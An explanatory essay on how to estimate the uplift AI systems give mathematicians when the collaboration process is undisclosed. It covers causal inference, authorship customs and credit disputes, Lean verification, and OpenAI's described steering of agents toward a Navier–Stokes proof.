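# Measuring AI uplift when the human-AI collaboration process is undisclosed

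## What is AI uplift, and how does it differ from credit?

AI uplift is the difference that access to an AI system makes to what people can achieve. If a chemist finishes a piece of work in two days with an AI system and would have needed five days without it, the uplift is three days. Researchers can estimate uplift fairly directly when they can watch some people work with the system and others work without it. They could not make this comparison for many of the best-known AI-assisted results of 2026, especially in mathematics. Outsiders saw a finished proof that people and an AI system had both worked on, but had no full record of who or what did which part.

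One example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. It had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to a system built on an unreleased language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, including code and mathematical argument. People direct a language model with a prompt, which is a written question or instruction. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. An agent is a language model set up to work through a task in many steps, running code or looking things up and choosing its next action based on what it finds. The group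 that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and all the work on Navier–Stokes together took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

OpenAI's staff made decisions throughout the effort, which they started after hearing a rumor that two problems of this rank had been solved. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and put that solution in their prompts. Later they passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The announcement describes these decisions and includes the proof, but not the prompts or the messages. A reader cannot tell from it how far mathematicians would have got without the system, or how far the agents would have got with less direction.

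### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

The definition fits on one line:

Uplift = E[Y with AI] − E[Y without AI]

Y is the outcome the investigator chooses to measure, such as whether someone solves a problem or how many hours it takes. E is the expected value, the average over a population of people and tasks. Statisticians use the same formula for the effect of any treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote it as T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), with t for the treatment and c for the control, or comparison condition.

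The average combines the effects on individuals. The effect on one person is the outcome that person would have with the treatment minus the outcome they would have without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot spend that same year on the standard one. The unobserved outcome is the counterfactual, what would have happened had one input been absent. The problem hardly matters for a light switch, because anyone can flick it on and off and safely assume that the room has stayed the same in between. But a mathematician who has read an AI system's proof is in the fourth-grader's position, because she cannot go back and attempt the problem without having seen the answer.

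What investigators can do is compare groups. Suppose they take 200 experts and assign them by chance to two groups of 100. In the group working alone, 10 solve a hard problem. In the group with an AI system, 80 solve it. The uplift is 80% minus 10%, or 70 percentage points. (A fuller design adds a third condition, in which the AI system works alone.)

The experiment can't show whether any particular one of the 80 people who succeeded with AI needed it. Because random assignment made the groups comparable, about 10 of the 100 people in the AI group would have solved the problem unaided. So at most about 10 of the 80 successes, or one in eight, would have happened anyway. The number could even be zero, if the AI system caused exactly those 10 people to fail. A single published proof provides much less evidence than this experiment, because it is one outcome with AI and has no comparison group.

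"Without AI" also needs defining, since people always work with some tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies, which are experiments on how AI access changes people's performance. Some of these studies limit the control group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the comparison is "always relative to something". For a theorem, the deadline matters just as much. An AI system might greatly increase the chance that someone solves a problem by the end of the year but barely change the chance that anyone ever solves it.

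Some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide performance with AI by performance without it, which gives 8 in the example above. A rise from 1% to 8% also gives 8, though it adds 7 successes per hundred people instead of 70. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given people a new ability. This warning is useful when the task is making a weapon. For research results, the difference is usually more informative because it counts the additional successes.

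The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the difference can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for that reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral "treatment effect" and also documents how organizations use "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK government's AI safety institute applies it to help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for gains of one model version over another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion itself "not well defined" and argues for measuring success separately at several points in a laboratory procedure instead of giving a single verdict.

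These disagreements matter because people act on uplift estimates. Developers have tied safety commitments to them. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Governments that require safety evaluations of the most capable models also draw on uplift studies, as do the evaluators who advise them. Readers often can't see the process in these studies either. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the researchers expected three never to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' summaries often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

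### Credit, autonomy and uplift

People often confuse three questions about an AI-assisted result: who deserves credit, how autonomous the AI system was, and how much uplift it provided. Credit is the recognition and responsibility that a community assigns through authorship, acknowledgment, citation or priority. Autonomy is how far the system carried the task without human choices along the way. (Steering means the human choices that direct the system during the work, from picking the problem to selecting among outputs.) The answers to the questions about credit and autonomy do not determine the uplift.

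Suppose a number theorist gives an AI system a problem on Monday that she would have solved herself by Friday. The system writes forty pages with no further help, and she finishes checking them and has her theorem on Wednesday. The system did nearly all the steps, but the uplift is only the two days it saved her.

Suppose a topologist has been stuck on a question for years when an AI system suggests, in one sentence, that he translate it into the language of another field. He spends the next twelve months working out the proof and writes every line of it. Judged by who worked out the steps, the proof is human, but if he would otherwise have stayed stuck, the uplift is the whole theorem. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue similarly, about real papers in information theory, that a short lemma (a smaller result on the way to a theorem) can deserve prominent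 disclosure if it removes the main obstacle. They also doubt that a percentage split between human and machine means much. More formal methods, such as Shapley values, which average what each contributor adds, face the same difficulty.

Credit can also differ from autonomy. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia, a research agent built at Google DeepMind, produced all of the paper's mathematical content, and no human intervened in the calculation. A human still wrote and signed the final version, because the mathematicians involved held that authors are accountable for everything in a paper and that only people can bear that accountability. The mathematicians who first encountered these constants had worked out some examples but did not know how to determine all of them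 in closed form, which suggests that the agent provided real uplift. The amount depends on what they would have found with more time, which nobody observed.

People who took no part in the work can also deserve credit. Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. They have a claim to recognition whatever the agents went on to do. But mathematicians without the AI system could read their work too, so an uplift calculation should include it both in what is possible with the system and in what is possible without it.

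Holland distinguished asking for the effects of a cause from asking for the causes of an effect. Uplift is the first kind of question, since we start from access to an AI system and ask what changes. Disputes over credit involve the second kind, since people start from the theorem and work backward through everyone and everything that led to it, with no natural place to stop.

People use the word "autonomy" loosely, though it looks like the easiest of the three to report. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described "autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians. Both parts of that description are fair, because the agents did the mathematics and people decided which problem they worked on and what material they had to work with. Feng and colleagues propose grading results on two separate scales,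 one for the AI system's share of the work (from "primarily human" to "essentially autonomous") and one for mathematical significance. Two scales are clearly better than a single label, but a result could be at the top of both even if a human team was about to publish it anyway.

### What a Lean check shows

OpenAI released its proof in a written version and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A small core program called the kernel does the checking. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in the file follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file declares or imports. Another command lists the axioms, and any gap the author left open appears in that list. In a stricter procedure for high-stakes cases, someone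 trustworthy writes the theorem statement separately, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

A proof that passes Lean's checker is very strong evidence of correctness, stronger than most human refereeing, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, without proving anything about the actual Riemann hypothesis. An expert has to read the statement and confirm that it matches the claim.

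A Lean check also doesn't show who found the proof. The kernel would accept the same file whether a person wrote it, an AI system wrote it, or a person found the argument and an AI system translated it into Lean. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI used one model to find the proof and a different one, GPT-6 Astra, to write it in Lean, which took another 17 hours. Someone who studied the style of the Lean code for clues about the discovery would be studying the output of GPT-6 Astra, which didn't find the proof.

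*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a system called LeanMarathon that formalized seven theorems in Lean over three runs. Anyone with the files can confirm that the proofs have no gaps, but the only evidence that the runs were autonomous is the developers' description.

The text of a mathematical paper does not reveal how much AI contributed to it either. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a thought experiment with two identical papers, one made without any AI and the other generated entirely by it. Tian and Narayanan point out that human verification does not change where an argument came from. Even if authors have checked a paper carefully, readers who want to know the origin of its arguments need some account of the process.

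### Degrees of non-disclosure

The most informative account would be a process log, a time-stamped record of prompts, outputs, tool calls, human decisions and failed attempts. Readers usually get a disclosure statement instead, in which the authors describe how they used AI, and these statements vary a great deal.

The more generous disclosures give a detailed account but no logs, as OpenAI's does for Navier–Stokes. It includes dates, numbers of agents and the main human interventions, and OpenAI says it offered to show all the prompts to two mathematicians working on a related problem. Outsiders can use such an account to list the points where people steered the agents, but they cannot check that the list is complete or see how close the agents already were when they received a hint. Even a perfect log would record only the outcome with AI, though it would make it possible to rerun the session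 with one human input removed.

More often, authors disclose that they used AI but say little else. Tian and Narayanan collected several such papers. In one, Gu and Sellke disproved a roughly ten-year-old conjecture with a counterexample that GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly found, but the public record does not show whether the model produced it from a single prompt or after a long exchange. Another paper names three models as development tools without specifying what each did. Readers can classify these results as achieved "with AI" but cannot tell what kind of access or how much expert guidance that involved.

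Some authors hide their use of AI entirely. This distorts estimates of uplift the most, because the result passes for unaided human work and makes people without AI look more capable than they are. It is also hard to detect. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an article on AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, points out that if mathematicians automatically mark down theorems that involved substantial AI help, authors have an incentive to hide that help.

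## How has mathematics shared out credit among people and computers?

Authors who fear that colleagues will think less of an AI-assisted theorem are worried about credit, which mathematicians give mainly through the names at the top of a paper. Those names are not much help in estimating uplift, because mathematicians have long followed customs that reveal little about who contributed what, even when no computer was involved.

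### Credit among people

Mathematicians usually list a paper's authors alphabetically, whereas in laboratory sciences the first author has usually done the most. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) gives the reasons: coauthors seldom have separate roles, their ideas grow out of long discussions, and it is "often meaningless" to ask who contributed which idea. The society adds that scholars in other fields often misunderstand the custom, and that this misunderstanding sometimes harms young mathematicians.

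Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, estimated how common the custom is. The difficulty is that names can fall into alphabetical order by chance. If two authors order their names by contribution, the result will be alphabetical about half the time, and for n authors the probability is 1/n!. Waltman therefore gave each paper the score

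(a − 1/n!) / (1 − 1/n!)

where a is 1 if the names are in alphabetical order and 0 if they are not. The average score estimates the share of papers whose authors chose the order on purpose. For mathematics papers with more than one author, published from 2007 to 2011, it came to 73.3%. For science as a whole in 2011 it was below 4%.

Some mathematicians have gone further and agreed in advance to ignore who did what. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked together at Cambridge in the first half of the twentieth century, and *Hardy and Littlewood* (Harman, 2014) counts around one hundred joint papers. MacTutor's *Harald Bohr* reproduces an account by their friend Bohr, a Danish mathematician, of the four half-joking "axioms" they had drawn up for the partnership. The first was that what they wrote to each other didn't have to be right. The second was that neither had to read or answer the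 other's letters. The third was that they would preferably not think about the same detail at the same time. The last was that a paper could carry both names even if one of them had contributed nothing to it. *Littlewood, John Edensor* quotes Bohr more fully and explains that they needed the last axiom because otherwise one or the other would keep objecting to being named.

*Hardy Littlewood Rules for Mathematical Collaboration* quotes a 1919 letter to the philosopher Bertrand Russell in which Hardy complained that Littlewood contributed "ideas and ideas only" and left him all the tedious part. He was describing one period from one partner's side, so nobody should apply the complaint to a hundred papers, but it contains more information about the division of labor than all the bylines together.

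From the 1930s, a group of mostly French mathematicians published textbooks under the name Nicolas Bourbaki, hiding even the identities of the contributors. One member would draft a chapter, the others would criticize it harshly at a meeting, and someone else would write the next version, until everyone accepted the text. The group did not advertise its membership, which changed over the decades. Readers who saw the name Bourbaki on a book could infer little more than that the whole group endorsed the contents.

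The Polymath projects also used a collective name, but they left a full record. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem by posting short comments in public. The first project looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements). Gowers and Nielsen (2009), in *Massively collaborative mathematics*, counted about 800 mathematical comments from 27 people over 37 days. The project's paper appeared under the name D. H. J. Polymath, whose initials come from the theorem. Readers can still see in the threads who said what and when, including the ideas that failed.

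These threads are about as close as human mathematics has come to a process log. The dates on the comments settle many questions of priority, but they don't show how much difference each person's presence made. If one participant had stayed away, another might have had the same idea an hour later. A remark that looked useless might also have prompted the idea that worked. The threads also leave out what people thought about before they started typing.

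### Computers before language models

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976. They published it in two parts in 1977, the second with John Koch, a graduate student who worked on the programs. They had found a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to appear in any smallest counterexample. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of them could. The papers listed the three people as authors and described what the computer had done. Critics mostly argued about whether a proof that nobody could check by hand counted as a proof.

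The computer's part was less mechanical than this summary suggests. In a later account for general readers, Appel and Haken recalled that while they were developing the list, their program began to surprise them by combining the tricks they had given it into strategies often cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They did not list it as an author, and a reader who knew only the byline and the standard summary would conclude that people had the ideas and the machine did the checking.

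In the next famous case, the machine found the argument. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they are after searching for about eight days. McCune was the only author of *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997), though he was open about the program having found the proof. Readers could see exactly what the program had contributed, because the paper included the derivation and it was short enough to check by hand. They could also see that, besides writing EQP, McCune had set the limits of the search, and that an earlier theorem by Steve Winker had reduced the problem to an easier one.

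Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was published under one name, and its formal verification under 22. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales finished the proof in 1998 with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It relied on such extensive computer calculations that the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics*, after years of work, said they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. The journal published it in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to check every step with proof assistants, programs similar to Lean. The team finished in 2014, and its paper, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, appeared in 2017. Most of its 22 authors had no part in discovering the original argument. They were credited, with good reason, for making it certain, but counting names would give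 far more weight to the check than to the discovery.

Doron Zeilberger, who works on combinatorics, was the only well-known mathematician of this period who regularly credited his computer by name. Since the late 1980s he has listed it as a coauthor called Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "3B1", after the AT&T model he was using. Ekhad is the only author of some papers. Many of these papers prove identities between sums, for which a program finds a short certificate that a reader can verify with routine algebra. Zeilberger used the name partly to argue that computers deserve more recognition. Readers can tell from the name that a program did something substantial, but they have to look at the code and the text to find out what, since Zeilberger wrote the programs and chose the problems, and he has kept the name while replacing the hardware.

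In 2021 mathematicians used machine learning at an earlier stage, to help find a statement to prove. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković et al., 2021) describes work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with several university mathematicians. In one project they trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometric measurements. The network did much better than chance, which suggested that a relationship existed. The team then identified the few measurements that most affected the predictions. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, knot theorists at Oxford, used these to guess a formula, found that it failed for some knots, and proved a corrected version. All the paper's authors were people, from both DeepMind and the universities.

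The paper explained each of these steps, but readers still disagreed about how much the network had mattered. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Ernest Davis (2021) argued that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot theorem, though he gave the network a much larger role in a second project on the mathematics of symmetry. Davis could dispute what would have happened without the network because the original paper described the process, whereas its list of authors offered no evidence for either side.

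### Who should sign a proof that an AI system found?

Computer-assisted proofs stayed rare enough that mathematicians could let individual authors decide how to share credit. In 2026 language models began to solve long-standing open problems one after another, and the mathematical community, OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to deciding whose names to put on the results.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) sets out the community's position that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations. If they can't trace where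 an idea came from, they should say so in the paper.

Publishers already had a similar rule. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's statement, and the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also excludes generative AI from authorship because it cannot be held accountable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has stricter criteria, which Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes. Each author must be an identifiable human being, have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and take full responsibility for the content. The ACM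 also does not currently allow collective authorship, so its rules, read literally, would exclude D. H. J. Polymath as an author.

The best argument for these rules is that other people can hold an author to account. If a proof has a gap or fails to credit earlier work, a person can explain the problem, correct it and lose some reputation if they were at fault. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, treats moral responsibility as the deciding point, because nobody can hold these agents morally responsible for what they contribute, however capable they become. A reader of Silicon Reckoner wrote that accountability is only meaningful if it can make a difference to whoever bears it.

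A second argument is that naming a model as author could hide its debt to the many people whose work it draws on. The Leiden Declaration warns that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite what they combine. For example, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quoted Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's remark that someone had to "reverse engineer" examples found by Anthropic's model Claude before anyone knew that they relied on work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Students have a similar worry. When Caltech undergraduates planned a contest in which teams would work on open problems with AI, thousands of people signed a letter of protest. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports their fear that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

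Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia who belonged to the declaration's working group and writes the blog Silicon Reckoner, defends the rule without claiming that it follows from the concept of an author. In *mathematics is not rational really* he calls it political in Aristotle's sense, a decision about the common good, in which mathematicians choose what kind of community to have. This defense is more robust than one based on what machines can do, because it still holds when the machines improve. It also means accepting that the rule was never meant to describe how a proof came about.

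OpenAI thinks authorship should describe who did the intellectual work. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results whose arguments, according to the company, came entirely from its system. Staff had used the same model to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. OpenAI accepted responsibility for correctness but declined to claim human authorship, because doing so "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". There is a strong case for this. Universities punish students for putting their names on arguments they did not find, so it would be odd for a professional code to require researchers to do it.

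Under the ACM's rules, a theorem can have no eligible author. If a person types one prompt and a model returns a complete proof, the model is ineligible because it isn't human, and the person may well not have made the required substantial intellectual contribution. Tao, who supports the Leiden rule, suggests in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that authors should not publish unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on the result, with correct attributions. Someone who passes this test has done intellectual work and can answer questions. But a mathematician could pass it for a proof she first saw last month, so it tests understanding but doesn't establish where the proof came from.

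Others dispute the link between authorship and responsibility directly. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but denies that authors need to. Large collaborations support this point, since few of the thousands of physicists on a particle-physics paper could defend all of it. Another of Harris's readers proposed a compromise: an AI system could be a coauthor while the human authors remained responsible for everything, as the ACM already requires. Harris's side can also answer the charge of misrepresentation. One participant in a debate on Silicon Reckoner noted that mathematicians can restrict authorship to humans and still cite results that AI systems produced. A paper can also describe an AI system's role in its text without listing the system as an author.

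### Company names and model names

OpenAI listed itself as the only author of its May 2026 paper on the unit-distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses this choice in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. After his co-blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

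Fortnow agreed in this case. He compared the paper with the one confirming the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line. But that paper also names nearly three thousand people at the end, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should do the equivalent and provide a corresponding author. One of his readers called the omission of names deceptive marketing ahead of a stock offering. Harris quotes an unnamed Leiden Declaration author who called it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit. Arguably, though, OpenAI gets plenty of credit as the paper's only listed author.

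Bubeck's argument is strong as a claim about causes, since nobody could have prompted the model for a proof without the people who built and trained it. But the same reasoning extends to the chip designers and to everyone whose theorems were in the training data, with no clear stopping point. Fortnow would follow the usual custom of citing those mathematicians without listing them as authors. A company signature also makes steering harder to study, because readers don't learn which people made choices during the work or whom to ask about them.

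Anthropic has credited Claude itself, though not consistently. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company credited a Claude model with a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes it as a proof by Alpöge "working with Claude". Perhaps Alpöge contributed much more to the Riemann proof than anyone did to the VP ≠ VNP proof. The difference could also reflect who wrote the announcement and where it appeared, and readers can't tell which explanation is right from the names alone.

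Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?* describes a compromise tried in physics. A February 2026 paper by four theoretical physicists also listed Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This satisfies the rule that authors must be human by naming a person to represent a contribution that the paper attributes to a program.

### The forwarded emails

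Fortnow also offers a thought experiment. You are writing a paper with a student by email, and the two of you put in equal effort, so you will both be authors. Then you discover that the student was mostly forwarding your messages to ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow thinks the student should no longer be an author, but he admits that it would feel strange to write the paper as a single author.

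It feels strange because the usual reasons for authorship conflict. The student did too little to qualify, and COPE's rule excludes ChatGPT, although it did about half of the mathematics. Only you can take responsibility, but a byline with your name alone would suggest that you had done twice as much as you did. A disclosure statement could correct this if you found out about ChatGPT's part in time to write one. But authors can only disclose what they know about their collaborators, so if you had not found out, you would have published a paper with two human authors and a sincere statement that neither of you used AI.

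When you make the discovery, the list of authors shrinks from two names to one, but the emails, the ideas and the order in which they arrived stay the same. A researcher who classified papers by their authors would first count yours as a collaboration between two people and then as solo work, and would be wrong both times. Replacing the student's name with "ChatGPT" would not supply the counterfactual needed to measure uplift either. You might have solved the problem alone with another month, or you might have got the same answers a week sooner by asking ChatGPT yourself.

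Fortnow's view of released models has a similar consequence. He argues that once a company releases a model, the model becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves an open problem with it need not add the company as an author, even if a single prompt was enough. That seems a sensible rule for allocating credit. But if OpenAI's staff got a proof from a model before its release, and an outsider got the same proof from the same model and prompt afterwards, OpenAI would sign the first paper and the outsider would sign the second, though the model did as much in both.

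### Responsibility and priority

A byline records fairly reliably who answers for a result, and the paper's date helps show who has a claim to have got there first. AI can make being first almost unrelated to causal importance. Scientific American described two groups of researchers who used ChatGPT and reached overlapping results. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 one morning, and Seyoon Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. Ananth was not surprised, because "everybody has access to it". If either group had never started, the world would still have had the result by that afternoon, so by a strict counterfactual standard each group added a few hours at most. Yet nobody would conclude that neither group deserves credit.

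Near-ties of this kind, and quarrels over them, are older than AI. Juhász, one of the knot theorists from the DeepMind project, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that scooping and poor attribution have always been more common in mathematics than mathematicians like to admit. Sometimes a person forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" the idea in good faith. So the names on older papers are also an imperfect record of where the ideas came from, which matters to anyone using those papers as a baseline for work without AI.

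Some mathematicians want credit to track contributions more closely. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting the human authors with what remains, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. This would base credit on a counterfactual, but it measures what people add to AI, whereas uplift is what AI adds to people, and the two need not sum to anything meaningful. A paper's credit would also shrink whenever a better model came out. To apply the rule, an evaluator would need an experiment to establish what the tools can do without the authors' help.

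Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want hiring committees to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. If that happens, mathematicians will have less reason to fight over bylines, and perhaps less reason to hide their use of AI. Until then, counts of theorems signed by Claude, by OpenAI or by people will mostly reflect differences in signing policies.

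## What do the published accounts of AI-found proofs say about the human part?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published narratives of how their systems found particular proofs, which include far more about the human part than an author line does. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof deserves a close reading because it covers a very large effort in some detail, and because a mathematician working on neighboring problems says the company first told him its own role was much smaller.

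### Seven choices by OpenAI's staff

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named seven of these in 2000, and only one had fallen since. The researchers had been training a new model for four days, and its benchmark scores had jumped. What followed, as OpenAI describes it, involved at least seven human choices:

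1. The staff decided to start. They set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones.
2. They divided the agents by version of the problem. The official Navier–Stokes question has four versions. Someone can win by proving that the fluid always stays well-behaved (versions A and B) or by proving that it can break down (versions C and D). Separate groups of agents received each pair.
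3. They added a set of easier problems. One was whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down when no outside force acts. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and, to the staff's surprise, proved that they can.
4. They took agents off the other Millennium problems, because the Euler result had made Navier–Stokes look the most promising.
5. They put the Euler solution into those agents' prompts.
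6. They swapped in a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
7. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later merged the results. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected the most useful insights from each group, and the staff used them in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

The proof arrived on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

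None of these choices involved fluid mechanics. Agents produced both the Euler solution and the insights that Codex merged. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluids or could have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If that is right, the staff acted less like coauthors than like the director of a large institute, who influences what it discovers by deciding which departments get funding.

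It is hard to tell how much each choice mattered, because the staff changed several things in quick succession. The Euler solution took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the Navier–Stokes proof came at most 38 hours after it. In that time the staff added agents and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched models and merged ideas between groups, but OpenAI doesn't say when. Any of these four changes might have been decisive. The newer model might have found the proof from the problem statement alone, or the older one might have found it once given the Euler solution. OpenAI doesn't report how any group did without the merged ideas, and nobody can isolate the effect of each change using a single run.

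OpenAI's decision to start followed a rumor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The rumor was wrong, since the work behind it was on the Euler equations and solved no Millennium problem. It still gave the staff a reason to spend a great deal of money that week. But OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on these problems at some point anyway, so the rumor may have affected when the proof happened more than whether it happened.

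Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gives these totals but doesn't describe the failed attempts. The Navier–Stokes share comes to about 13 million tokens per agent, very roughly the length of a hundred novels.

Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Mills. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Nobody outside OpenAI could have bought it at the time, because the model was unreleased. So even if we knew how much the system had helped OpenAI's staff, we would know little about the uplift for a number theorist with an ordinary subscription.

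Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. A Lean proof doesn't depend on a written one, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem. But it suggests that GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version, did more than translate the written proof. OpenAI's account of the 88 hours explains where the written argument came from, but gives much less information about the argument that the computer checked.

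### The method the agents could look up

The agents could read a cached copy of the internet, and the published literature already contained a strategy for showing that the equations break down. According to Quanta Magazine, in 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found a scenario in which the Euler equations might break down. They then proved that the equations do break down there, using computers to account for every possible numerical error. Similar techniques became the main way to attack both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes problems. But a cylinder has walls, and the fluid in the prize problem extends in every direction without a boundary.

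Luis Martínez-Zoroa used no computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised in Madrid. He and Córdoba concentrated on a term that most experts left out of the problem. The term represents an outside force on the fluid, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. According to Scientific American, most experts assumed that any breakdown would be the same with or without it.

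Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a solution from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force acting on it. They combine the layers in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", and the resulting flow has a singularity. Versions C and D of the prize problem require a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough even though the force on every layer is smooth. By 2023 the two had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a rough force. The remaining problem was to build a cascade in which the total force stayed smooth.

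OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle for Navier–Stokes, and another group using AI had already done so for the Euler equations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI also places its 166-page proof in a line of research that includes their work.

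Nobody knows how long people would have needed for the last step. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves". That may mean he thought it was within reach, but he did not say how long he thought it would take.

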